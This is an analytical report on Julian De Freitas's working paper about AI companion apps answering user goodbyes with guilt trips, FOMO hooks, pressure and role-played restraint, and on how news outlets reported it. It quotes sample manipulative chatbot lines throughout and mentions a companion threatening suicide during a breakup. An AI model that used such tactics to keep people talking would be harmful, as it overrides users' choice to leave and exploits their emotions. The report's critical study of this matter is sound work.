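# How the press and public debate received Julian De Freitas's findings on manipulation by AI companion apps

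## What did the study test, and what did it find?

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* is a working paper, a draft circulated for comment before journal publication. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School posted it in August 2025 with two co-authors, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan Uğuralp. It is about how AI companion apps, which are chatbots sold as a friend, partner or confidant, respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers report that several popular apps often reply with a guilt trip, a teasing hint or plain pressure to stay. They call this emotional manipulation and class it as a dark pattern, a design that steers users towards what serves the company and undermines their own choice or interest.

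De Freitas is an assistant professor in Harvard Business School's Marketing Unit and directs its Ethical Intelligence Lab, according to the HBS AI Institute. His earlier experiments found that talking to an AI companion temporarily eases loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger does.

In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), De Freitas gives 28 million active users for Character.AI, 4 million for Chai and 2.5 million for Replika, and notes that such apps typically make money from engagement. In *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues walked through five popular companion apps and recorded how they did this. The researchers bought subscriptions and in-app currency, and on HiWaifu they met a full-screen video advertisement every time they opened a chat. A firm that earns money this way gains from each extra visit or minute,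 and a goodbye is its last chance to prolong the session.

In a pre-study of real users on three apps, De Freitas and his co-authors found a farewell in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, more often in long ones. Apps can therefore use a tactic that depends on a farewell in only a minority of conversations, though perhaps the ones in which users treat the chatbot most like a person.

### The app audit

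To test how the apps respond to farewells, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 of the companions' next replies from each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, a wellness app. The abstract's phrase "1,200 real farewells" rather obscures the fact that the users were simulated.

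Two of the authors read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. The most common was the premature exit, a suggestion that the user is leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). In emotional neglect, the chatbot implies that it will suffer if the user leaves ("I exist solely for you, remember?"). In emotional pressure to respond, it demands an answer ("Wait, what? You're just going to leave?"). The FOMO (fear of missing out) hook hints at something the user will lose by going ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"). Physical or coercive restraint is usually role-play in which the character blocks the way, for instance by grabbing the user's arm. The rarest tactic was to ignore the goodbye and carry on with the earlier topic.

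At least one of these tactics appeared in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. None appeared in Flourish's replies. The reported average of 37.4% (374 of 1,000 replies) excludes Flourish; with all six apps included, the share would be 31%. The abstract of the first version gave 43%. The average also weights every app equally, whatever its size.

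The two coders agreed almost perfectly, but they were authors who had devised the categories together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between outsiders would be. The boundary of the mildest category, premature exit, is also debatable, since a polite host might say "You're leaving already?" to a guest. Premature exits appeared in 34% of the replies coded as manipulative.

A second difficulty is that the rates for PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI partly reflect which characters were popular at the time. These apps offer many characters, and the team chose at random among the popular ones on the screen. A character written as a possessive boyfriend may grab a wrist simply because the role calls for it. The user still gets the same reply, but it is harder to tell whether it comes from the company, the underlying model or the character's creator.

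### Do the tactics keep people talking?

The audit could not show whether such replies make people stay, so the researchers tested this in a May 2025 experiment (Study 2) with 1,161 adults, each paid $3. Participants chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the team had built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and then sent one of three ready-made farewells. Jessie gave one group a scripted friendly goodbye and each of the other five groups one of the tactics, in wording taken from the audit. The researchers did not test the ignored goodbye. Participants could then end the conversation by clicking a button and confirming, or continue for up to ten more minutes.

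All five tactics led users to stay longer, send more messages and write more words than the friendly goodbye did. The FOMO hook had by far the largest effect and produced the paper's best-known figure, that manipulative farewells raise engagement "by up to 14x".

After a friendly goodbye, participants sent 0.23 further messages on average, so most sent none. After the FOMO hook, they sent 3.60. That increase of 3.37 messages is a little over 14 times the 0.23 baseline (the ratio of the two averages is nearer 16). Time in the chat rose from 16 seconds to 98, and words typed from about 2.5 to 17. The most effective line in the study therefore added roughly 80 seconds and three or four very short messages. The other four tactics drew between 0.93 and 1.59 messages, increases of about three to six times the same small baseline.

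An average near one message is consistent with many people answering Jessie once and leaving, and the transcripts support this reading. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied to the scripted line. In 75.4% of them, the participant restated the wish to leave. About 43% of the participants were polite about it, offering reassurance or promising to come back later, and about 15% pushed back ("Are you threatening me?"). Outside the FOMO group, much of the measured engagement was people saying goodbye again. Everyone sampled from the FOMO group showed curiosity, typically by asking what the "one more thing" was. The line nearly guarantees that response, since participants could find out only by writing back.

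Participants also rated their feelings on 100-point scales, and De Freitas and his co-authors tested statistically which feelings could account for the extra engagement. Curiosity accounted for part of the FOMO effect. Anger accounted for some of the added messages and words under all five tactics but none of the added time, which is consistent with short, irritated replies. Enjoyment and guilt did not account for any of the extra engagement. De Freitas and his co-authors use the word "manipulation" mainly because people stayed longer without enjoying it more.

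Study 3, with 1,160 adults, repeated the comparison between the FOMO hook and a neutral goodbye after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The effect was as strong as before, and the length of the earlier chat made no difference to it. Curiosity averaged about 68 after the hook and 50 to 52 after the neutral line, while enjoyment stayed around 57 in both. This replication makes the FOMO effect the best-supported result in the paper. The explanation for the effect is less certain because participants rated their feelings only after the extra chatting was over. Those who reported more curiosity also tended to report more enjoyment (a correlation of 0.74), so separating the two depends partly on statistical modelling.

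### What the tactics cost the firm

One participant in the May experiment posted a screenshot of Jessie's farewell on Reddit, where other participants described the chatbot as "clingy" and "possessive". The researchers say those threads prompted Study 4, which tested whether the tactics might hurt the companies that use them. Its 1,137 adult participants read a short written exchange from an invented company, Companiona, instead of chatting themselves. They then rated whether they would quit the app, whether they would warn others about it, and whether the company was liable and deserved a lawsuit.

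For each tactic, the table shows its frequency in the audit, its effect in the May experiment, and how much readers wanted to quit in Study 4. The first column adds up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages | Further seconds | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
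| FOMO hook | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3.2% | – | – | – |

Restraint and emotional neglect scored badly on every measure of risk to the firm. The FOMO hook scored no worse than the neutral line on any of them, even though readers rated it as more manipulative, so they seem not to have minded the manipulation much. This makes the hook the attractive option for a company, which is why De Freitas and his colleagues warn regulators about it.

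The abstract states the legal result too simply. Answers to the two questions about liability and lawsuits were not consistent enough to combine, so De Freitas and his colleagues analysed them separately. Only restraint and neglect raised the scores on both.

The first two columns of the table also show that the apps' most common tactics were the least effective at keeping people in the conversation. The FOMO hook, which was more effective, appeared in about 58 of the 1,000 audited replies from the five apps that used any tactic. If companies had tuned their farewells for retention, one would expect them to use it more, although an experiment on strangers is a poor guide to what keeps a devoted user in the conversation.

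### How far the results reach

That gap between strangers and devoted users is the main limit on the experiments. Every participant was a paid adult, most had no history with Jessie, and each saw a single scripted line in a single session. The abstract describes all the samples as nationally representative, but the body of the paper describes only those in Studies 3 and 4 that way. The paper has no findings on adolescents, repeated exposure or psychological harm, which the authors list among the questions for later research.

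Attachment could weaken or strengthen the effect, because regular users may have learned to ignore the tactics or may find them far harder to resist. De Freitas leans towards the second view. In his 2026 paper on attachment, he argues that a chatbot's show of distress triggers the user's urge to care for others, so leaving means both losing a comfort and abandoning someone who seems to be in need. He predicts that guilt appeals will work better on more attached users. His data do not yet support this, since guilt explained none of the effect in the May experiment and emotional neglect drew the fewest extra messages. He and his co-authors had expected guilt to be weak in a one-off chat, which is reasonable, but the prediction about attached users has not yet been tested.

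*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) later reported a diary and interview study of 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The sample is too small to estimate how common this behaviour is, but these were real users with relationships to lose, and the behaviour resembles what the audit elicited with a simulated user.

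The paper offers no evidence about intent. De Freitas and his co-authors write in places that platforms "actively exploit" the farewell, but they leave open whether the replies come from optimisation, developers' instructions or a by-product of training, and whether designers know how common they are. The replies could still be called a "dark pattern" despite that uncertainty. Rauh and colleagues, for example, define the term to cover any interface that benefits the designer at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended. An accusation of deliberate manipulation would need internal documents or testimony, which the study does not have.

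### The Flourish contrast

The paper comes closest to evidence about design in its result for Flourish, where it found no manipulative farewells. De Freitas and his colleagues infer from this that such farewells are not inevitable. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of humanlike chatbots, makes the point more strongly, calling such manipulation "a design choice rather than an unavoidable feature" of AI companionship.

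Flourish answered 200 goodbyes without a manipulative reply, so an app can avoid such replies. But it differs from the other five apps in several ways. Its chatbot, Sunnie, is a well-being coach that recommends exercises and encourages contact with other people, and it has little in common with a romantic partner or a fantasy character. A comparison with this one app cannot isolate which difference matters. Flourish also offers in-app purchases, according to its App Store listing, so the contrast is not between businesses and a charity.

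De Freitas also has a financial tie to the company behind Flourish. He co-wrote *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial of the app with 486 students and discloses that he advises the company and holds shares in it. The disclosure does not give a start date for either, so it is unclear whether he had a stake at the time of the audit. The tie has no bearing on the figures for the other five apps, but the one favourable result in the audit went to a company in which the audit's lead author has, at least since then, held a financial interest.

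### Publication status

De Freitas was still citing the study as a preprint in May 2026, nine months after he posted it. He used a rewritten abstract for a Harvard webinar in April 2026, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, and again in August for a talk in the HBS AI Institute's series *The Prompt* (2026). Neither event notice names a journal. The new abstract gives the audit result as "over one-third". It also reports, as the 2025 abstract did not, that curiosity produces less engagement when people perceive an intent to manipulate.

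## How did news outlets report the study, and how accurately?

Two early accounts of the study came from organisations connected with its authors. On 2 September, msg global, where co-author Ahmet Kaan Uğuralp works, published *When saying goodbye isn’t enough* (2025), a post for business readers. Harvard's own news site, the Harvard Gazette, covered the paper the same month in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), which draws on an interview with De Freitas.

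Much of the wider coverage seems to go back to an article by Marlynn Wei in Psychology Today. In *Harvard Research Finds That AI Is Emotionally Manipulating You*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Tangermann credited Psychology Today with spotting the study. Marketing Magazine, a Malaysian trade site for marketers, ran the same text under the title *Harvard Research Uncovers the Emotional Tactics Behind AI Chatbots*.

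Two other outlets, the Indian broadcaster NDTV and the British entertainment site LADbible, probably borrowed wording without naming their source. NDTV published *Harvard Study Finds Popular AI Chatbots Use Emotional Manipulation*, and LADbible published Moorhouse's (2025) *Harvard study claims AI is manipulating us by using very human tactic* on 4 October. Both articles say apps use the tactics "in a bid to stop users from leaving", which is Tangermann's phrase with three words added. Both also quote a chatbot asking whether the user is "leaving me already", although the line used in the experiment has no "me". The shared addition suggests a common source.

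WIRED ran a story on 1 October 2025, but later pieces in LADbible, The Star and Tech Policy Press do not credit it. The Register also covered the study. On 28 October, the Malaysian newspaper The Star ran *Harvard researchers just documented how AI emotionally manipulates people*, a column syndicated from the American business magazine Inc. The columnist credited Wei and Tangermann and took De Freitas's remarks from the Gazette.

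Ten months later, Karpas (2026) did some fresh reporting for a Tech Policy Press podcast episode, *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, interviewing De Freitas and an outside researcher, Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology.

| Account | Date | Share of replies called manipulative | What the audit is said to have covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| msg global | 2 September 2025 | about 40% | "over 1,000 farewells" that the researchers sent |
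| Harvard Gazette | September 2025 | more than 37% | conversations in which users announced they were leaving |
| Tangermann, Futurism | undated | 43% | 1,200 "real farewells" |
| NDTV | undated | 43% | 1,200 "real farewell messages" |
| Moorhouse, LADbible | 4 October 2025 | 43%, and also more than 37% | 1,200 "farewell interactions" |
| The Star, from Inc. | 28 October 2025 | 37% | 1,200 "real farewells" |
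| Karpas, Tech Policy Press | 2 August 2026 | nearly 40% | five popular apps |

### Why some outlets printed 43% and others 37%

In the first version of their paper, De Freitas and his co-authors wrote 43% in the abstract and 37.4% in the results. A later version of the abstract has 37%. Psychology Today, Futurism and The Register used the figure from the first abstract, while the Gazette used the one from the results.

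The paper's counts support 37.4%, but the abstract's figure is harder to explain. Without Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five apps, the other four average 43.4% (347 of 800 replies). That is close to the abstract's figure, but the match may be a coincidence.

LADbible presented the two conflicting percentages as separate findings, so a reader would assume that they measured different things. Moorhouse reported that 43% of 1,200 interactions used one of the tactics, and a paragraph later that the researchers "also found" manipulation in more than 37% of conversations. The sentence with the 37% figure closely follows the Gazette's wording.

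Even outlets that used the better figure, 37%, usually applied it to the wrong total. The Star's columnist wrote that six apps responded manipulatively to 37% of 1,200 farewells, which would be 444 replies. The audit found 374, because the 37% excludes the 200 farewells to Flourish, the wellness app. Futurism and NDTV applied 43% to the same 1,200, which would be 516 replies. The columnist's mistake is understandable, since the paper's revised abstract also pairs 37% with 1,200. Karpas avoided the problem by describing an audit of five apps, but didn't tell listeners about the sixth.

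The use of any average probably matters more than the choice between 37% and 43%. The rates ran from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, and none of the seven accounts in the table gives a figure for an individual app. The 2025 articles that named apps chose the better-known ones. The Gazette named Chai and Replika, while Futurism, NDTV and The Star named those two and Character.AI. Together these three apps gave 142 manipulative replies out of 600, or just under 24%. No account mentioned PolyBuzz or Talkie, which raised the average, until Karpas listed all five apps. Someone who used Replika or Character.AI and read about the study in 2025 would therefore have overestimated how manipulative their app was in the audit.

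Futurism made a plainer mistake in its picture caption, writing that "almost half of the most popular AI companion apps" use manipulation to stop users from leaving. The study found the tactics in five of the six apps it tested, as Tangermann correctly reported in the article below the picture. The caption writer seems to have mistaken a percentage of replies for a percentage of apps. The error makes the practice look less widespread among companies than the audit found.

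### "Real" farewells

Futurism, NDTV and The Star all reported that the researchers had analysed real farewells. The phrase comes from the paper's abstract, but it is misleading because a language model played the user and only the apps' replies were real.

Tangermann added to the confusion by writing that the 1,200 farewells came from "real-world chat conversation data and datasets from previous studies". That sounds like the pre-study, in which the researchers looked at real conversations, but only to learn how often people say goodbye. NDTV's sentence was even less accurate because, as worded, it means that the farewell messages themselves contained the guilt trips.

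The Gazette did not use the word "real", but it reported manipulation in more than 37% of conversations "where users announced their intent to leave", and few readers would guess from this that the users were simulated. The clearest description came from msg global, which wrote that the researchers had sent farewells to the apps and categorised the responses. Its writers presumably found the study easier to describe because one of its authors was a colleague. Journalists who relied on the abstract had little reason to suspect that the users were not real. When De Freitas gave a talk in August 2026, the HBS AI Institute advertised it with a rewritten abstract that refers to "an audit of leading AI companion apps" and no longer gives the impression that real users were studied.

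The replies would count as manipulative whoever received them, but the error matters because it implies that the audit shows how often actual users receive such replies. The audit cannot show that, because it used new conversations of four exchanges each, whereas some users have talked to the same character for months.

The Star's columnist slightly misreported the pre-study, writing that between 11% and 23% of users signal their departure, when the researchers had counted conversations. One person may say goodbye every time and another never, so the share of users could be quite different.

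### How large was the effect?

Most outlets conflated the audit of companion apps with the experiments. The Harvard Gazette opened by reporting that companion apps answered farewells manipulatively and that "in response, users stayed on the apps longer". The extra time and messages came from paid participants talking to the researchers' own chatbot, Jessie, and no one measured how long users of Replika or Talkie stayed. Karpas also conflated the two, moving straight from the five apps to "tactics that increased engagement".

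The Gazette also reported that users stayed longer and sent more messages "in all six categories". The researchers tested only five, leaving out replies that ignore the user's goodbye and continue the conversation. The error is minor, since that tactic accounted for about 12 of the 374 manipulative replies in the audit.

Tangermann's claim about time is less accurate. He wrote that participants on average stayed five times longer than after a neutral farewell, but that figure fits only the FOMO hook. People who received that hook stayed for 98 seconds, compared with 16 seconds in the neutral group, an increase of about five times the baseline. The average across all five tactics was about 60 seconds, nearly four times as long as in the neutral group, and the average for the two weakest tactics was about 42 seconds.

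The Star's column repeated the five-fold figure for time, along with up to 14 times more messages and up to six times more words. All three are increases under the FOMO hook, but the columnist wrote "up to" only for messages and words, so the figure for time reads as the typical result. msg global reported that people exposed to manipulative tactics sent "14 times more words", but that figure is for messages.

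None of the seven accounts explained how small the quantities were. The Gazette, Futurism, NDTV and The Star reported "up to 14 times" without the baseline of 0.23 messages, so readers could not tell that the strongest tactic had produced between three and four messages. The multiple is correct, but I think this is the most misleading omission in the coverage, since a reader might well imagine that the apps kept people chatting for hours.

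Tangermann also described the experiments as an analysis of chats from 3,300 participants. That total comes from the paper's abstract and is a little low, since the three experiments had 3,458 participants. Of these, 2,321 chatted with the bot, while the other 1,137, in the study of risks to companies, only read an exchange.

### A reversed finding about risk

A columnist in The Star made the most serious error of interpretation. After explaining that manipulative farewells can make people want to quit an app or warn others about it, the columnist concluded that "the tactics that work best in the moment" might also be the most likely to backfire. The study's results were close to the opposite. The FOMO hook worked best and carried no more risk than a polite goodbye, while emotional neglect drew the fewest extra messages and was among the riskiest tactics. Coercive restraint was the only tactic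 that even partly fit the columnist's conclusion.

The mistake matters because it suggests that the market will correct the problem on its own. Companies would have a reason to drop the most effective manipulation if it drove customers away, but the FOMO hook doesn't give them that reason.

msg global got the pattern right, reporting that the FOMO hook and the premature exit bring relatively little backlash. Its advice to companies is odd, though. It recommends "positive, polite, curiosity-driven prompts" over coercion and guilt. Curiosity is how the FOMO hook works, so a company could follow this advice and end up with the most effective manipulative tactic in the paper.

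Karpas also understood that the hook works partly because people do not object to it. She said the other tactics are weaker because people notice guilt and coercion and put up "mental guardrails". The data only partly fit this explanation. The line in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm drew more messages than the much milder "You're leaving already?" In the transcripts the researchers read, about a third of the people who answered the arm-grabbing line reacted negatively, with replies such as "weirdo...". Noticing the manipulation can therefore lead to more messages, because some people write back to complain. At one point in the episode, De Freitas also treats FOMO and premature exit as the same thing, which the paper does not.

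The Star's columnist wrote that people stayed "because they felt manipulated". This is partly right, because anger explained some of the extra messages, but it does not describe the people who stayed out of curiosity. According to the newer abstract from the HBS AI Institute, perceiving an intent to manipulate reduces curiosity-driven engagement, though the columnist could not have known that in October 2025.

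### Did the companies mean to do it?

Several outlets made claims about intent that went beyond the evidence. Tangermann inferred from the apps' "default behavior" that their creators are trying to prolong conversations. NDTV described the tactics as "designed to stop users from leaving", and The Star's columnist wrote that the AI had "learned" to use them.

In the paper, "default" has a narrower meaning. The manipulative replies appeared after only four exchanges, so the researchers concluded that the behaviour did not depend on a long relationship with the user. This is evidence about when the behaviour starts, but it doesn't establish whether it is intentional. msg global reported De Freitas's view that companies may not always realise what their chatbots are doing.

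The paper's wording still encourages the stronger reading. De Freitas and his co-authors write that some platforms "actively exploit" farewells, and they take the result for Flourish as support for their assumption that design intent influences an app's behaviour. Journalists who repeated the stronger reading were following the paper's wording, though not necessarily its evidence.

They also drew broader conclusions from Flourish than one app can support. NDTV treated it as proof that manipulation is not inevitable, which is fair but limited. Tangermann called manipulative design "a business consideration", and The Star's columnist called it a choice. None of the three mentioned De Freitas's financial tie to the company behind Flourish, though writers in 2025 could not have learned of it from the disclosure described earlier, which dates from 2026.

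Some headlines also stretched the findings from companion apps to AI in general. In its headline, Futurism described AI as "emotionally manipulating you", while LADbible referred to a "terrifying warning" about AI "manipulating us", above a line reading "The end is nigh". The study did not test general-purpose assistants, as Tangermann and NDTV both explained further down in their articles. Moorhouse did not explain this and brought in fears of AI ruling over humanity, which are unrelated to the study. The same article does quote the paper's conclusion at length, including its concession that some of the tactics may seem benign.

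### Company replies and criticism

None of the seven accounts in the table includes a response from PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI or Chai, or mentions asking for one. That is a notable omission, since the stories accuse named companies of manipulating their customers. A company might have disputed the choice of characters, for example, or said whether it had ever instructed its chatbot to discourage goodbyes. Either answer would have helped show whether the companies intended this behavior, on which the study has no evidence.

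These accounts also do not quote any researcher who criticises the study, or mention weaknesses that a sceptical colleague might have raised, such as authors coding their own categories or strangers standing in for attached users. Luria, the one outside expert interviewed, spoke about dark patterns and chatbot regulation but did not assess De Freitas's methods in the episode. Futurism and LADbible warned that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed, and the Gazette and The Star called it a working paper. NDTV and Tech Policy Press did not indicate its status.

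Justin Hendrix, who hosted the Tech Policy Press episode, came closest to challenging the findings. He asked how anyone could know that people were not staying simply because they enjoyed the conversation. Karpas answered that De Freitas had surveyed participants afterwards about why they continued, and that enjoyment did not rise with engagement.

The answer is broadly right, but it makes the survey sound more direct than it was. Participants rated statements about how they had felt just after the chatbot's farewell, such as "I felt like it would be fun to continue the conversation". Study 3 provides better evidence. In that study, enjoyment was about the same after the FOMO hook as after a neutral goodbye. Enjoyment is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the groups, at least among adults who had first used the chatbot a few minutes earlier.

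## What has De Freitas told interviewers?

Much of what De Freitas has said publicly about manipulative farewells appeared on Harvard's own news site. Its writers interviewed him about AI wellness apps in June 2025, about the farewell study that September, and about grief over chatbot updates a year later. He spoke to Karpas for Tech Policy Press in August 2026. No interviewer presses him on his methods in the published interviews. His message varies with the audience, and his data don't fully support two of his firmest claims.

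### Advice to companies

In September 2025, De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that all the tactics raise engagement in the short term, but that some could lead to lost users, bad word of mouth or even legal liability. He said companies should think seriously about dropping the tactics, or "consider maybe only using some of them rather than others".

The second option, his milder advice from 2025, is surprisingly permissive. A company following it could keep the FOMO hook, which in his own data held people longest and made readers no more inclined to quit, complain or sue. In August 2026 he told Karpas that effective tactics which people don't notice are "particularly pernicious perhaps", and gave the FOMO hook as his example. That concern was already in the paper, but he didn't pass it on to companies in the 2025 interview.

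His warning about legal liability also rests on weaker evidence than a company might assume, because it comes from members of the public who read one exchange from an invented firm. They held the firm more responsible for the arm-grabbing reply than for the neutral goodbye, but even then they leaned against suing. Their average score for whether the company deserved a lawsuit was 37 out of 100 for that reply and 17 for the goodbye.

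He had asked more of companies three months earlier in *Got emotional wellness app?*, a Harvard Gazette interview about apps that offer emotional support but aren't regulated as medical products. He said their makers should plan for users in crisis. He said at least one app his team had tested recognised the word "suicide" and offered a mental health resource, but the apps were unprepared for other ways users might express a wish to hurt themselves. He also suggested testing updates first on less invested users, such as those on free versions, and giving users a community where they could share their experiences. He asked companies to consider whether they should use manipulation at all.

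When an interviewer asked whether manufacturers know about the harmful effects, De Freitas said "we cannot know for sure". He thought they might be unaware of particular manipulative replies, but that they often optimise for engagement and so know in general that their models learn to keep people on the app. His inference is plausible given how these companies make money, but the audit cannot confirm it.

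### "No one should feel like they're immune"

De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette in September 2025 that "no one should feel like they're immune to this," because the apps' tactics work on a general population after only five minutes of conversation.

Both reasons hold for the FOMO hook, the only tactic the researchers tested after five minutes or in live chats with a nationally representative sample. De Freitas spoke of "these tactics", which extends the result for one tactic to all five.

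The larger leap is from an average to "no one". After the emotional neglect line, participants sent 0.93 further messages on average. Since nobody can send a fraction of a message, at least 7% of them must have sent none. The true share was probably much higher, because the standard deviation of 2.20 suggests that a few people wrote a lot while many wrote little or nothing. Responses to the FOMO hook also varied widely, with a standard deviation about as large as the average. Some participants evidently left without replying, but a single farewell can't show whether they would have done so every evening for a month.

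The remark is more defensible as a warning against complacency. The participants were ordinary adults with no attachment to Jessie, and the tactics still delayed them on average, so people would be unwise to assume that only the lonely or infatuated are susceptible. De Freitas has since been more careful about differences between people. Discussing users' grief after chatbot updates, he told the Gazette's Sy Boles (*Chatbot attachment issues*, 2026) that nobody knows how much of the reaction comes from the users themselves, who may have fewer offline friends. He suspected a combination of that and the apps' design.

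### Do people fail to notice the FOMO hook?

De Freitas told Karpas that people are "not very good at detecting that they're being manipulated" by the hook. His main request to regulators is therefore to define which "imperceptible tactics that influence consumers" are acceptable.

The study's own ratings fit this poorly. Readers in Study 4 found the hook more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, though they were no more willing to punish the company for it.

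In the paper, De Freitas and his co-authors suggest that the hook's friendly tone may "buffer or obscure" its manipulative nature, which would explain the mild reaction. In the interview he chose the second explanation, that the tone hides the manipulation, but the ratings better fit the first, that it softens the reaction. Across the experiment, readers who perceived more manipulation tended to be readier to punish the company, so something about this message probably offset that tendency, and its politeness is a reasonable candidate.

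His version still has some support. The researchers asked Study 4 participants directly about manipulation, which can make people notice what they would otherwise have missed. The comparison was also not preregistered, and the neutral line was so flat ("Okay. That's all for now") that a rating above it could still be low. In the live chats from the May experiment, only 4.1% of the sampled people who answered the FOMO hook reacted negatively, though people may recognize a trick and still want to hear the "one more thing". Testing his claim would require measuring perceived manipulation among people who had just been chatting, which none of the experiments in the 2025 paper did.

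The HBS AI Institute's rewritten abstract complicates the claim further, because the institute calls the perception of manipulative intent "an important cognitive defense" there. If so, some people detect the manipulation while it is happening, and detecting it helps them. Regulators could then make the hook easier to recognise instead of banning it.

The chatbot laws now popular in American states would not do that. Karpas reported that most of the bills rely on transparency, often by reminding users at intervals that they are talking to a machine. Such reminders do not address the tactic itself. Luria, the outside researcher in the same episode, objected that very few users don't know they are talking to a machine, and that knowing it does not change how they respond.

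The word "imperceptible" could also matter in law. De Freitas and his co-authors argue that the tactics match the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) description of designs that obscure, subvert or impair consumers' autonomy, and the language on "subliminal" techniques in the European Union's AI Act. The FTC's wording can cover a tactic that people see and respond to anyway, but "subliminal" is a worse fit for a sentence displayed on the screen in plain English. In June 2025, De Freitas had described the Act more broadly, as also covering manipulative or deceptive techniques that exploit vulnerable people. This broader reading probably gives him a stronger argument.

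In the June interview with the Harvard Gazette, De Freitas proposed that regulators require companies to explain how they prepare for crises and for the risks of emotional attachment. He said companies should also have to justify making a chatbot humanlike, since people grow more attached to chatbots that seem human.

### The case for attachment

De Freitas does not want to stop people from becoming attached to chatbots. He told Karpas that, in theory, developers could provide the benefits without the harms. She traced the farewell study to his earlier finding that companions made people feel less lonely. In October 2025, while newspapers were still reporting on guilt-tripping chatbots, he presented that earlier finding at *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a research seminar at Sasin, a business school in Bangkok.

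De Freitas is fairly careful about how much companions help. In June 2025 he said that a short daily conversation reduces loneliness "at least temporarily". In his May 2026 paper on attachment, he says that the relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up from one session to the next. He also cites a study where texting daily with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. He objects that the human pairs had met briefly in person and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Both objections to the comparison are fair, although being able to meet is also one advantage of a human friend.

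The paper applies attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. An attached person wants to stay close to the other, suffers when separated, turns to the other for comfort, and draws enough security from the relationship to explore the world independently. De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four signs. In one of his studies, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship.

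He concedes that the evidence is weakest for the fourth sign, the security to go out and do other things. Part of it comes from the trial of Flourish, in which students who used the app felt more connected to their university than students who received no intervention. That comparison does not show whether the AI companion or simply having a helpful activity made the difference. De Freitas also has a financial interest in the company behind the app, so his optimism about well-designed companions deserves the same scrutiny as his criticism of the others.

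De Freitas says that dependable support from a companion encourages a healthy, secure attachment, while erratic support can produce an anxious one, in which the user keeps seeking reassurance. In June 2025 he compared unhealthy attachment to an abusive relationship, in which users stay with an app despite the harm it does them and may put the app's needs above their own. The remedy in his paper is for companies to keep features that support secure attachment, such as constant availability, validation and empathy, and to remove abrupt updates, guilt appeals, simulated distress and role-play in which the companion restrains the user.

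Whether companion apps should keep validating their users is debatable. De Freitas himself told the Harvard Gazette that these apps may agree with users who are wrong. The psychologist Anat Perry made a similar complaint in November 2026, when she and De Freitas were both guests on the Gazette podcast *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (Laine Perfas, 2026). Perry argued that a chatbot that always takes the user's side removes the friction through which people grow "socially and morally". A companion could pass De Freitas's test for secure attachment by being perfectly reliable, even if it never told its user to apologise to anyone.

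The list of features to remove has a gap too, because it omits the FOMO hook. The paper is mainly about farewells that make the chatbot seem hurt or needy, and a hook like "I want to say one more thing" doesn't do that. But De Freitas also proposes a wider test, whether a feature supports the user or makes it harder to leave, and the hook would fail it.

### From marketing towards consumer protection

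De Freitas has changed how he introduces the problem more than how he views it. The abstract for his September 2025 talk in the MIT Media Lab's *AHA Speaker Series* (2025) opened with apps whose session lengths "rival gaming platforms". That language came from the original paper, which asked what trade-offs the designs pose for marketers. By April 2026, he was opening with people who use companions for emotional support and calling the farewells a "relational dark pattern". The abstract still mentioned the costs to companies, but lower down.

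His subject has also widened. The 2025 paper excluded general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, while his research on grief includes ChatGPT users alongside Replika users. His defence of attachment has hardly changed. In June 2025 he said that emotional attachment "per se, is not problematic", and in September 2026 he told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se". Both times, he saw the danger in what a company might do to people who had become attached.

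Consumer protection therefore best describes his position, even though he works in a marketing department and increasingly writes about mental health. He borrows his measures from marketing, including lost customers and word of mouth. Much of his concern is about mental health, especially in the interview on wellness apps. But in that interview he also suggested that the FTC might take the leading role, after describing how such apps escape the rules for medical devices. The farewell study fits the FTC's concerns better than a health regulator's, because it measured whether people left when they wanted to, not whether staying made them unwell.

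## How far did the findings enter the disputes over Character.AI, teenagers and ChatGPT?

The study has had little visible part in the disputes that made its subject newsworthy. There is no clear sign that any court filing, hearing, bill or official report relies on it. At least one advocacy group has mentioned it alongside the deaths of teenagers who used chatbots. Otherwise, the study and the disputes share only a theme. Families, attorneys general and OpenAI have all been dealing with people who become too attached to a chatbot, but seldom with how the chatbot responds when a user says goodbye.

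### The Character.AI lawsuits

The best-known lawsuit predates the paper. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had died by suicide that February. The case may have influenced the study. De Freitas and his co-authors cite a CNN report on it and say they hope to inform the policy debate around such disputes. They mention Chai in the same sentence, citing a news story about a man's death.

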